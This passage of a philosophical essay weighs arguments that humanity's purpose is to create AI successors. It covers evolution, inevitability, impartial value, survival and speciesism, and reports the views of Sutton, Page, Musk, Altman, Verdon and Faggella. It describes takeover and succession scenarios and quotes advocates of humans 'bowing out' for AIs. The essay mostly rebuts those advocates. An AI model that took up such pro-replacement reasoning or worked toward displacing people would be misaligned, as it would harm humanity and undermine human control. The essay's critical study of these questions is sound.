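Each upload may freely choose every step, as Butler's mill owners chose their looms. Nick Land had welcomed such a process, but Bostrom wanted to stop it. He thought this would take a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, such as a world government or a superintelligence, that could protect ways of life that would otherwise be outcompeted. This remedy is also alarming, because people under a bad singleton would have no rival to move to.

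In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took the first scenario to its limit and pictured a society of economic and technical marvels without a single conscious being to benefit from them. He called it "a Disneyland without children". George Eliot had described much the same world in 1879, but Bostrom also explained how competition could lead to it. He didn't claim that it would, because consciousness may turn out to be necessary for advanced thought, or useful enough to survive.

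### Joy's refusal

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, turned against the Singularity because he found the forecasts convincing, though he had not campaigned for it before. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil at a conference and read an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His reply, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he worried that his own work might be helping to build the machines that would replace us.

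Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for Yudkowsky's institute, list Joy's article among the warnings about machines whose goals differ from ours, but Joy's main fear was somewhat different. He thought that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves, and because small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He also rejected Hans Moravec's comparison of humans to the robots' parents, writing that the robots would "in no sense be our children".

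Yudkowsky and Bostrom then hoped that somebody would build a superintelligence safely. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should agree not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries. This precedent is encouraging, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Joy knew that relinquishment would need verification, but he did not work out the details.

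### Would a superintelligence find moral truth?

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can still defend something like Yudkowsky's early view. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that natural selection explains why people love their children but not why some people conclude that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They attribute that conclusion to reasoning. If they are right, a much better reasoner might reach it too, and go further.

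People sometimes change what they want because of an argument. Someone who stops eating meat after reading about factory farms usually cared about suffering already, and learned from the argument what that concern required. The paperclip machine has no such concern for an argument to appeal to.

A moral realist could reply that anyone who really understands that suffering is bad will be moved to prevent it, so a machine that wasn't moved would not have understood. That may be right, but a machine doesn't need that kind of understanding to design weapons, run companies or predict what people will do. The realist would still have to admit that a very powerful machine might lack moral knowledge. Moral truths may well exist, and engineers may be able to build machines that care about finding them, but they would have to build that concern in, which Yudkowsky once thought was unnecessary.

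### Would human values last anyway?

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, doubts that machines pose a special threat to human values. He points out that values have always changed and will keep changing, with or without AI. Our religion, marriages and politics would have horrified many people in 1500. He argues that if a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future, our own descendants will ruin it within a few thousand years.

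This is a serious problem for the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because hardly anybody thinks that the world of 2026 is worthless by the standards of 1500. He could answer that he wanted our successors to inherit "metamorals" as well as morals, meaning the standards people use to decide that their morals need revising. Later generations can therefore disagree with us and still continue something we value. Also, the changes so far have all happened among people with much the same brains, who get bored, feel pain and miss their friends. The difference between us and a paperclip machine would not be just a few more centuries of the same kind of change.

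But that answer works less well for humans who rebuild their own minds. People who merged with machines, as Kurzweil hoped, could edit out boredom or grief, and their values might then drift as far as any machine's. Hanson's argument therefore makes transforming humans look riskier, but it doesn't make replacing them look any safer. It also gives us little reason to stop caring how values change, since people still teach their children a language even though it will change.

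### Bostrom's cosmic neighbours

In 2024 Bostrom circulated a paper, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", that questions how much weight human values should have. He suggests that powerful beings may already exist, such as alien superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. He calls them the cosmic host, and thinks they may have settled on norms for getting along. If so, we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. He says that insisting human norms prevail at any cost would be like joining a society and ignoring its customs.

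Bostrom still accepts the orthogonality thesis in this paper. If intelligence alone made a machine a good neighbour, nobody would need to take care to build it that way. But he has changed his view of what the machine should be for. He used to warn about losing what humans value, and he now thinks that caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth may be a fault. That brings him a little closer to the young Yudkowsky, who also wanted to serve a standard that humans had not set and did not yet know.

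The host is hard to take into account in practice because nobody knows whether it exists or what it wants. It might welcome a new superintelligence or prefer that we never built one, and we have no evidence to help us choose between these possibilities. Bostrom recommends humility, which is sensible advice for a newcomer. But humanity can respect a host without giving up its own place, and Bostrom does not ask it to make way for anyone.

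## Do the arguments for such a purpose succeed?

No argument so far shows that humanity exists to create its successors, though some give people a reason to want successors of a particular kind. The main arguments appeal to evolution, inevitability, the impartial value of minds, and survival. Defenders often switch between these arguments when someone objects, so it helps to number each argument's steps.

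### Evolution

1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence.
2. Intelligent machines would continue that tendency.
3. Humanity's role is to continue whatever evolution tends towards.
4. Making intelligent machines is therefore humanity's role.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist in Canada, won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he said that part of humans' role in the universe is to build intelligent machines, which will then do some designing of their own. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a universe that has gone from dust to stars, to life, and now to designed beings. He said that living things copy themselves without knowing how they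 work, whereas people will understand the minds they design and can therefore change them much faster. He thought we should be proud of starting this stage.

The contrast between copying and designing does not fit present AI very well, because engineers train these systems and then have to investigate what they have made. Even if it did fit, being part of a sequence does not give anyone a duty to bring about the next stage. The longest stage of the universe will come after the stars have burnt out, but nobody thinks people have a duty to bring that about.

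Premise 1 is also doubtful. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1995) says, "There is no progress in evolution", and that much of it leads to simpler bodies. The column Science Musings (1996) explains that he attributed complicated creatures like us to random variation. Living things cannot get much simpler than bacteria, so variation can only spread towards complexity.

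Suppose that 16 lineages start at level 0, the simplest possible. At each step, half the lineages on every level move up one and the other half move down one, or stay where they are if they are at level 0. After four steps, six lineages are at level 0, four at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. The highest level has risen at every step although nothing favours complexity, and level 0 still has the most lineages. Historians descended from the lineage at level 4 would find that their own ancestors had become more complex at every step.

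Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, disagreed with Gould about how much depends on luck. He pointed out that similar traits have often evolved independently, and that clever animals with large brains appeared separately among apes, dolphins and crows. This may mean that intelligence was likely to evolve eventually. But that would not make it humanity's purpose to create more intelligent successors, just as the repeated evolution of parasites does not make it humanity's purpose to create better parasites.

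Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether intelligence is a good way to survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, being small and living in a burrow helped animals survive. The comparison with horseshoe crabs is a little unfair, since it compares one species with a whole group whose member species came and went. Still, Klotz gives good reason to doubt that evolution has been heading toward intelligence.

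The most serious problem is in premise 3. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers describe what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. Premises 1 and 2 describe only what happens. Concluding that people ought to perform a role also requires a claim about what is worth doing, and premise 3 is that claim, stated without a reason.

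Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather and Darwin's most famous defender, thought premise 3 was backwards. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", he said that society makes moral progress by "combating" the cosmic process, his name for the struggle that produced living things. He says in *Evolution and ethics and other essays* that evolution might explain how people came to have both good and evil tendencies, but that it gives us no better reason than we had before to prefer the good. The next year he compared society to a garden, which lasts only while someone keeps weeding it.

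In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, a reply published that August, Leslie Stephen feared that people would lose such a fight because they had inherited the nature they were supposed to resist. But even if people expect to lose, that gives them no reason to help bring about what they are resisting.

The English philosopher Mary Midgley thought that believers in premise 1 had turned Darwin's theory into a religion. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), she described the "escalator fallacy", in which people replace Darwin's picture of life as a branching bush with a single moving staircase that carries life up to humans and then on to something superhuman. One of her examples was the biologist William Day, who foresaw a new species called "Omega man", perhaps with mechanical help. She later criticised Bernal's prophecies for exalting the intellect and despising the body. Her criticism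 explains why the top of the staircase always has more of whatever the writer admires, which for scientists is intelligence.

Defenders can reply that people may choose a purpose without finding it in nature, as Moravec recommended on the last page of *Mind Children*. This meets Hume's objection, but it makes premises 1 and 2 irrelevant. Whatever evolution tends towards, people still need a reason to choose machine successors over a long human future. And if only some people choose a purpose, describing it in cosmic terms does not make it humanity's.

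### Inevitability

Sutton gave Patel an argument that does not mention evolution:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. Succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is therefore inevitable.

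Step 1 is true, but it does not show that nobody can stop. The United States and the Soviet Union had no common government when they agreed to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Step 4 is the least secure, because power depends on who owns things, who obeys whom, and what the most intelligent want, as well as on intelligence. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb were cleverer than most of the generals and politicians, but they did not get to decide how to use it. This doesn't prove that people would stay in charge of a superintelligence, which might exceed us by far more than physicists exceed generals.

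Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto at which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there was virtually no historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This claim is surprising, since humans have wiped out many other species. Sutton agreed with him and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. If dominance can be avoided, the most intelligent beings can gain power without taking control of everything, and we cannot tell from step 4 which will happen. The speakers also agreed that individual decisions can matter, because history contains downturns that nobody foresaw.

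Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion covers very different futures, including one in which every person alive gradually becomes more intelligent and one in which machines kill everybody. Sutton told Patel that some of the possible outcomes would be bad. He had been more optimistic a few months earlier in Singapore, where he expected AI to be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). If some kind of succession is certain, people have more reason to care which kind they get.

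The argument also has to get from "it will happen" to "we should welcome it". Sutton makes this step in a single sentence in the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, where he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". Old age is inevitable for anyone who lives long enough, and it makes sense to prepare for it. But its inevitability doesn't mean that we should hurry it along, or that a miserable old age is as good as a comfortable one.

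Sutton went further in a 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI succession", quoted in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). He expected AIs to displace us from existence rather quickly, and said we ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This assumes that people should stay only while they are useful. We do not apply that rule to the old or the sick, and it would be strange to apply it to everyone.

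Believing that succession is inevitable can also make it more likely. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* models people deciding whether to make a sacrifice to join a campaign against AI replacing them. Suppose someone values winning at 100 and the sacrifice at 5. If joining raises the chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent, it is worth 10, so they should join. But someone who thinks the other side is almost unbeatable might expect joining to raise the chance only from 0 to 1 per cent, which is worth 1, so they stay at home. If enough people reason like this, the campaign fails for lack of members, even if it could have won. The model oversimplifies the dispute by treating it as a contest between two sides, but a forecast about what people will do can certainly change their behaviour.

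Even if successors are inevitable, it is hard to see how creating them could be humanity's purpose, since they would arrive, like the tide, whatever anyone did.

### Impartial value

This argument takes ethics more seriously, and it is harder to answer:

1. What matters is how well minds fare, whoever or whatever has them.
2. The resources that support humans could support more digital minds with better lives.
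3. People ought to bring about the outcome in which minds fare best overall.
4. People ought therefore to make way for digital minds.

Premise 1 has done much good, since it gives people a reason to care about strangers, foreigners and animals. *Eigenism* (2026), an essay on ethics for humans and AI, warns that premises 1 and 3 together may make humanity look like an inefficient obstacle to a better universe if digital minds turn out to be cheaper to run, faster to multiply and easier to keep happy.

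Imagine an island with one power station. It can support 100 people whose lives each have a value of 8, or 1,000 digital minds whose lives each have a value of 9:

100 × 8 = 800

1,000 × 9 = 9,000

By simple addition, the islanders should go. But if the digital minds feel nothing, their lives have no value for anyone, and the second total becomes 1,000 × 0 = 0. The islanders would have given up everything for the kind of society without consciousness that Eliot and Bostrom feared.

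Nobody knows yet whether such minds can exist. Most experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, were possible in principle. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes them as still largely hypothetical and states that, on most mainstream theories, current systems are unlikely to have moral claims.

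This uncertainty may not be enough to protect the islanders. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the digital minds feel anything, their expected total is 0.1 × 9,000 = 900, which is still more than the islanders' 800. Someone who simply adds up expected value should therefore replace a hundred people with machines that probably feel nothing. Many people will take this as evidence against premise 3.

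One flaw may be that it treats the islanders as containers for value. The American philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. I can accept an hour of pain at the dentist because I am the one who avoids toothache later, but an islander who dies gets nothing from the digital minds' happiness. If nobody creates the digital minds, they have no complaint, because they never exist to miss anything. If only those who exist, or will exist whatever we decide, have claims, then replacement means a loss of 800 and no gain that could outweigh it.

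That view has problems too. It seems to imply that there is nothing good about creating a happy child, though most people think there is something bad about creating one who will only suffer. But the islanders do not need to accept the whole view, only that a possible being's happiness does not entitle anyone to kill the people already there.

The arithmetic changes again if there is more room. Suppose there are 100 such islands, and the people keep one. The total is then

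800 + 99 × 9,000 = 891,800

With digital minds on every island, the total would be 900,000, and letting the people stay reduces it by less than 1 per cent. A strict maximiser would still evict them, but anyone who gives existing people even a little extra weight would not. Since space contains far more energy than humanity uses, the case for impartial value mostly supports adding minds and gives hardly any reason to remove existing ones.

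*Eigenism* also tries to block replacement by giving moral weight to wellbeing only when it is connected with the wellbeing of others. Billions of interchangeable agents with no ties to anyone would then count for little. This view seems wrong, because a hermit's toothache matters even if nobody else knows about it. It would also fail to protect humans from replacement by digital minds that were devoted to one another.

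### Survival

The argument from survival is the most modest, because it needs no claim that machines would be better than people:

1. Humans cannot survive for ever on Earth, or for long anywhere else.
2. Machines could.
3. If nobody survives to carry on what we value, it will be lost.
4. People ought therefore to build machines that will carry it on.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how public speakers reason about AI risk, found two who argued this way. They pointed out that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, and concluded that biological intelligence is only a brief phase.

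Premise 1 may be true, but like the death of the Sun in Lyotard's dialogue, it gives little reason for haste. The Earth will probably stay cool enough for us to live on for about another billion years. Pandemics and nuclear wars could come much sooner, but they are reasons to prevent them, and perhaps to settle other places.

Premise 2 is uncertain because a machine that can outlast a human body in a vacuum could still be part of a civilisation that destroys itself. Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, since the understanding needed for physics also lets a species build bombs. He thinks even machines with good aims might have this problem, because they could change their surroundings faster than they could predict the consequences. His evidence comes from a single species, so it cannot show that every intelligent being will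 endanger itself, but it does undermine the assumption that machines would be safe because they are sturdy.

If lasting were all that mattered, bacteria would make better successors than machines. They have already survived for billions of years, and we could send them to other planets fairly cheaply. Few people would find this comforting, because we want to preserve friendship, music and knowledge. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent machine need not care about any of these. Premise 3 therefore supports only successors that share much of what we value, and that are conscious if consciousness is part of what we value.

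Under those conditions, the argument does give a good reason to build something. If humans were about to die out whatever they did, it would surely be better to leave behind kind and curious machines than nothing. But that gives humans no reason to die out sooner, just as wanting to leave property to a loved one in a will is no reason to die early.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

People who resist replacement are often accused of speciesism, an unfair preference for one's own species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in defending animals. According to an article quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life forms.

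Singer had compared speciesism to racism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied in "The Human Prejudice", a 2006 essay published after his death, that racists rarely offer a person's race as a reason in itself, and usually invent some story about intelligence or character to back it up. But "Because he's a human being" is a perfectly good answer to someone who asks why you stopped to help a stranger. Williams also denied that human beings need to matter to the universe, which has no point of view and so can't find us important or unimportant. He thought our judgements have to start from what matters to us.

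He then imagined wise, fair and well-informed visitors from another planet who conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might find their arguments convincing and want to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?"

Singer objected that people ask this in wars to silence anyone who wonders whether their own side is right. He has a point, since loyalty has excused many crimes. But Williams's example is about people whom others propose to remove. Loyalty is a poor reason to attack others, but a much better reason to refuse to help destroy your own community. It also doesn't justify cruelty to animals, or to machines that can suffer.

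In 2025 Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defended a preference for humans without claiming that they are worth more. She conceded that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that applied only to biological humans, but thought this missed the point. She feels much the same about her species as about her family, whom she prefers to other people with similar qualities. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

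She does not want humans to stay the same for ever. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and approved of the next, and if people valued every generation for its own sake as well as for what it led to. She compares this to the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors. She contrasts it with a planet where chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. If human extinction were nearly certain, she would still think it worth building a good successor.

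Panickssery traces her preference to biology, but biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, which they do well to resist. An inborn preference therefore needs a further test, and a reasonable one is whether acting on it wrongs anybody. Hurting a rival wrongs the rival, but declining to build a successor wrongs nobody, because the successor does not yet exist. The preference would be harder to defend if people used it to justify mistreating conscious machines that already existed.

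The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that does not depend on biology. He argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) that people can value a particular thing, such as an old college or a friend, and not just the amount of value it contains. Someone who would swap a friend for a slightly better one has misunderstood friendship. If humanity is valuable in this way, it is a mistake to ask only whether something better could replace it.

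### Descendants and strangers

Robin Hanson thinks people draw the line between "us" and "them" in the wrong place. He argues that AIs would be our descendants, since we would make them and they would inherit much of our culture, and that fear of them resembles the ordinary suspicion of outsiders. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described a world run by emulations of human brains. He considers this world fairly positive, although many readers found it dystopian. In an interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he said he now fears this future will come later than he had hoped.

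Hanson is right that biological descent matters less than people think. On average, a descendant ten generations from now will inherit about a thousandth of any one ancestor's DNA, or (½)¹⁰, and may disagree with that ancestor about nearly everything. Sutton goes further and told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us.

But what we call our successors would not change what they do. Patel answered that Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that a future generation would be Nazis, however closely related to us. As with Moravec's comparison of robots to children, kinship does not settle important questions, such as how the descendants behave and whether their elders are still alive.

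Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, wrote the 2024 essay series "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI" partly in reply to Hanson. He wants people to meet artificial minds with curiosity and gentleness, while remembering that gentleness can get people killed. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and spent thirteen summers among them before one killed and ate him. Treating the bears as evil monsters would have been a mistake, but so was trusting them like friends.

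Carlsmith also points out that if we fear any machine whose values differ slightly from ours, we should fear other people for the same reason. If a small difference is enough to ruin the future, then each person has a reason to seize control from everybody else, which is what they fear the machine will do. To avoid this conclusion, he takes seriously the habits that let people who disagree live together, such as tolerance, fair dealing and respect for one another's boundaries. He thinks people may owe some of this to AIs as well.

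This seems a better model than permanent control or surrender. According to Rifat, Sutton himself has suggested that some advanced AIs should be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat them as slaves. That may be right, but humans could accept AIs as citizens without giving way to them, just as a country can grant citizenship to newcomers without making its existing residents leave.

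### Who would have the right to decide?

Even a sound argument for replacement would not give anyone the authority to carry it out. A surgeon who is right that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent. Creating a successor that takes over the world would affect everyone alive, most of whom have never heard the arguments.

In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, mentioned people who think the planet would be better off with AIs than with humans. He said he disagreed, and added that "we could take a vote on that". He clearly expected to win, but even if he lost, the vote would not justify replacing humans, because a majority has no right to end the lives of the minority.

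Sutton has two replies. He told Patel that most people have never had much influence over what happens, and do not control the atom bombs or even their own governments. This is true, but it doesn't justify making another such decision without their say. He also said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. In Toronto he had asked who should have the authority to choose goals for AIs, which is a fair challenge to anyone who plans to fix the machines' values permanently. But it applies equally to the builders of a successor, who would be settling the future for everyone else. Waiting also leaves people free to change their minds, while they may be unable to take power back once they have handed it over.

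In the same interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on people. If he means this, it rules out much of what he said in Shanghai, because nobody can make a voluntary decision to bow out on behalf of eight billion others.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict as a general rule, since one objector could have stopped the railways. The requirement is much more reasonable for a change that would kill people or take away all their power. People who want to merge with machines can ask for permission to do so and for protection for those who refuse. The merged might still gradually crowd out the others, so the protection would have to include land, income and a say in government. Advocates of replacement cannot offer such terms, because replacement works only if those who refuse also give way.

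## Has the idea influenced the people who build AI?

The idea has influenced people who build AI, though its best-documented effect was on Elon Musk, who objected to it. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI, which he helped found, exists because of a quarrel over whether digital beings should succeed humans. Some people who work on AI say they would accept such successors, but there is little evidence that this belief has changed what their companies build.

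A resemblance between two people's ideas is weak evidence of influence. Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", as the news site Axios put it, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In 1863 Samuel Butler compared people's future to that of dogs and horses, but Musk could easily have thought of the comparison independently. Stronger evidence would be a builder crediting an earlier writer or making a decision because of the idea.

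### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, at a party in Napa Valley, California. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He also thought life ought to spread through the galaxy, and that only digital life could do it. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page called him "specieist", and Musk replied, according to Astral Codex Ten, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

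Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who interviewed two of the guests for the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, describe Page's position slightly differently. They write that he expected humans to merge with machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. But the winners would be the best at getting resources, which does not make them better in any way people should welcome.

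The published accounts also differ on the date. Tegmark gives 18 July 2015, and Metz and colleagues place the quarrel in the same month, at a party for Musk's forty-fourth birthday. In *The control key* (2023), an article in Time, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The later date is more likely, because Tegmark was there and published his account within about two years. But Isaacson also describes Musk repeatedly raising the dangers of AI with Page, so the two men may have had much the same argument twice.

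If the quarrel happened in July 2015, it came only a few weeks before Musk's dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to OpenAI. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", Musk told a court on 28 April 2026, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, so it helped his case if the company had begun as a defence of humanity. However, he had already called the insult "the last straw" before he sued. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was also motivated by anger at losing DeepMind, an AI company he had invested in, when Google bought it. The quarrel was probably one of several causes of OpenAI's founding.

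In all these accounts, Page predicts succession and approves of it, but he never says that people exist to bring it about. These accounts come from other people, and Page does not seem to have published his own. It was Tegmark who connected Page's view with Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The Nation reports that Page personally recruited Kurzweil to Google in 2012, but he may have done so because he already agreed with him.

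Singularity writers had a more direct effect on DeepMind, a company that meant to build very intelligent machines. Its three founders had connections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced one of them, Demis Hassabis, to Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor when his firm put in £1.4 million. This was in 2010, years after Yudkowsky had turned against rushing to build a superintelligence.

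### Bootloaders and descendants

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears" to be so, without mentioning hope. Both posts are in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. By October 2026 he was describing "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. He no longer seemed to regret his forecast, which had barely changed in twelve years.

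Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* reads Musk's 2025 post as all but declaring that humanity's purpose is to create a superintelligence that would replace it. The bootloader metaphor supports this reading, but people also write "it increasingly appears" about things they dread. In court in 2026, Musk still warned that AI "could kill us all", and he said his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aimed for a symbiosis of humans and AI. He has therefore consistently predicted succession but wavered over whether to approve of it. His bootloader posts credit none of the earlier writers.

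Altman used the same metaphor in 2017, after he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI. Such an unusual phrase is better evidence of borrowing than a shared forecast would be, though Altman didn't say where he found it.

Altman's blog post *The Merge*, which contains the phrase, predicted that people would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought that superhuman AI probably could not be stopped and that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so he called merging with the machines "probably our best-case scenario". Like Alan Turing in his forecast, he assumed that the machines would want control. Altman predicted succession and approved of one form of it, but he didn't say that humanity had a duty to produce successors, and he ended by asking for worldwide coordination. He introduced the merge as a popular topic in Silicon Valley,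 where people were guessing at dates between 2025 and 2075. He didn't mention Butler, Clarke or Moravec either, but he may still have drawn on earlier writers, because ideas that spread through conversation leave few citations.

### Does Altman want humanity to go extinct?

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Émile Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", meaning someone who holds that humanity should die out and give way to posthumans. Torres argues that people who uploaded themselves would belong to a new species, so both of the futures Altman describes in *The Merge* end with our species extinct. Altman is certainly interested in uploading. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that "the full-on-crazy version of the merge" would put our brains in the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later he signed up with the startup Nectome, hoping to have his brain digitised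 after his death.

But people who want to be uploaded usually expect to survive the process. Whether they would survive depends on what makes someone the same person. Calling them pro-extinctionists ignores that question and suggests that they want people dead.

Altman also proposes much less in *The Merge* than Torres supposes. He wrote that merging could take many forms, including one in which we all become "really close friends with a chatbot". Torres objects that friendship doesn't sound like a true merge. That is fair, but it suggests that Altman was using the word loosely, which makes it harder to attribute the most extreme meaning to him. Torres also infers from Altman's wish for "one team" that everybody would have to become digital. But Altman described a team whose members care about one another's well-being, and people and their dogs already do that without being the same kind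 of being.

In The Nation, Torres writes that by Altman's own account, the best-case scenario is that most of us will be enslaved and then eliminated. But in the 2016 interview, Altman said "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" to describe what would happen if we did *not* merge, which he wanted to avoid. Torres makes a stronger criticism in asking who would get to merge and what would happen to everyone else, because Altman's post doesn't address this.

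Torres contrasts the 2017 post with one from 1 May 2026, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The contrast is weaker than it looks because, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* shows, Altman was writing about jobs and went on to say that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. He neither withdrew nor repeated his forecast about our descendants.

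Altman was more explicit the following month, when he and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that powerful systems must remain under human control and that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They also plan to build an automated AI researcher, and believe that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Even if they sincerely want people to stay in charge, they may be building something that makes that harder.

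Torres goes on to claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from those who fear AI to those who want to speed it up, agrees that our species has the role of starting an era of digital life. A handful of quotations from famous people can't establish that so many people believe humanity has this purpose. A survey could, but nobody seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome successors, let alone whether they think humanity exists to produce them. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 per cent, but this doesn't show what they wanted to happen.

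### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, which people can help by developing AI as quickly as possible. Verdon has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he does not mind much whether future intelligent systems are human.

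Verdon therefore predicts succession, accepts it, and gives people a role in it. His argument, which is mainly from thermodynamics, has the same gap as the argument from evolution. Many of his followers, unlike Nick Land, expect machines to serve people.

The movement has wealthy admirers. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to make very efficient computers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among the "patron saints" of his 2023 manifesto. The list also includes Kurzweil, Land and the economist Adam Smith, who are unlikely to have agreed about humanity's successors. Investors have a financial reason to want faster progress in AI, so it is hard to tell from their investments whether they share the movement's beliefs.

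### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, has made the clearest claim about purpose. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to produce a mind so capable and wise that people would be glad to let it decide the future of life in their place. He calls such a mind a worthy successor.

Faggella has two main criteria for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, and it must be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls this second ability autopoiesis, a term biologists use for the way living things produce and maintain themselves. The unconscious machines that George Eliot imagined would fail the first test. Most possible successors would fail at least one, so Faggella can consistently want a successor and oppose building whatever comes first. But a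 successor could meet both criteria and still treat living people cruelly.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further. The metaphor doesn't support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. It also presents people as mere carriers of consciousness, when they are the ones who have the experiences.

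The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy. This shows that the idea has reached people who build AI, but they may have attended for reasons other than agreeing with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella, an advocate of the idea, told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that Faggella thinks few people elsewhere share his own view.

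The strongest evidence from the event comes from a conversation over drinks afterwards, when a researcher at one of the major AI companies told Samuel it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level", he said, "I'm okay with it." But libraries contain much of the same writing, and nobody thinks human extinction would be no loss if the libraries survived. Moravec had also hoped that machines would carry on human culture, but Samuel does not report where the researcher got the idea.

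### Why the idea might appeal to builders

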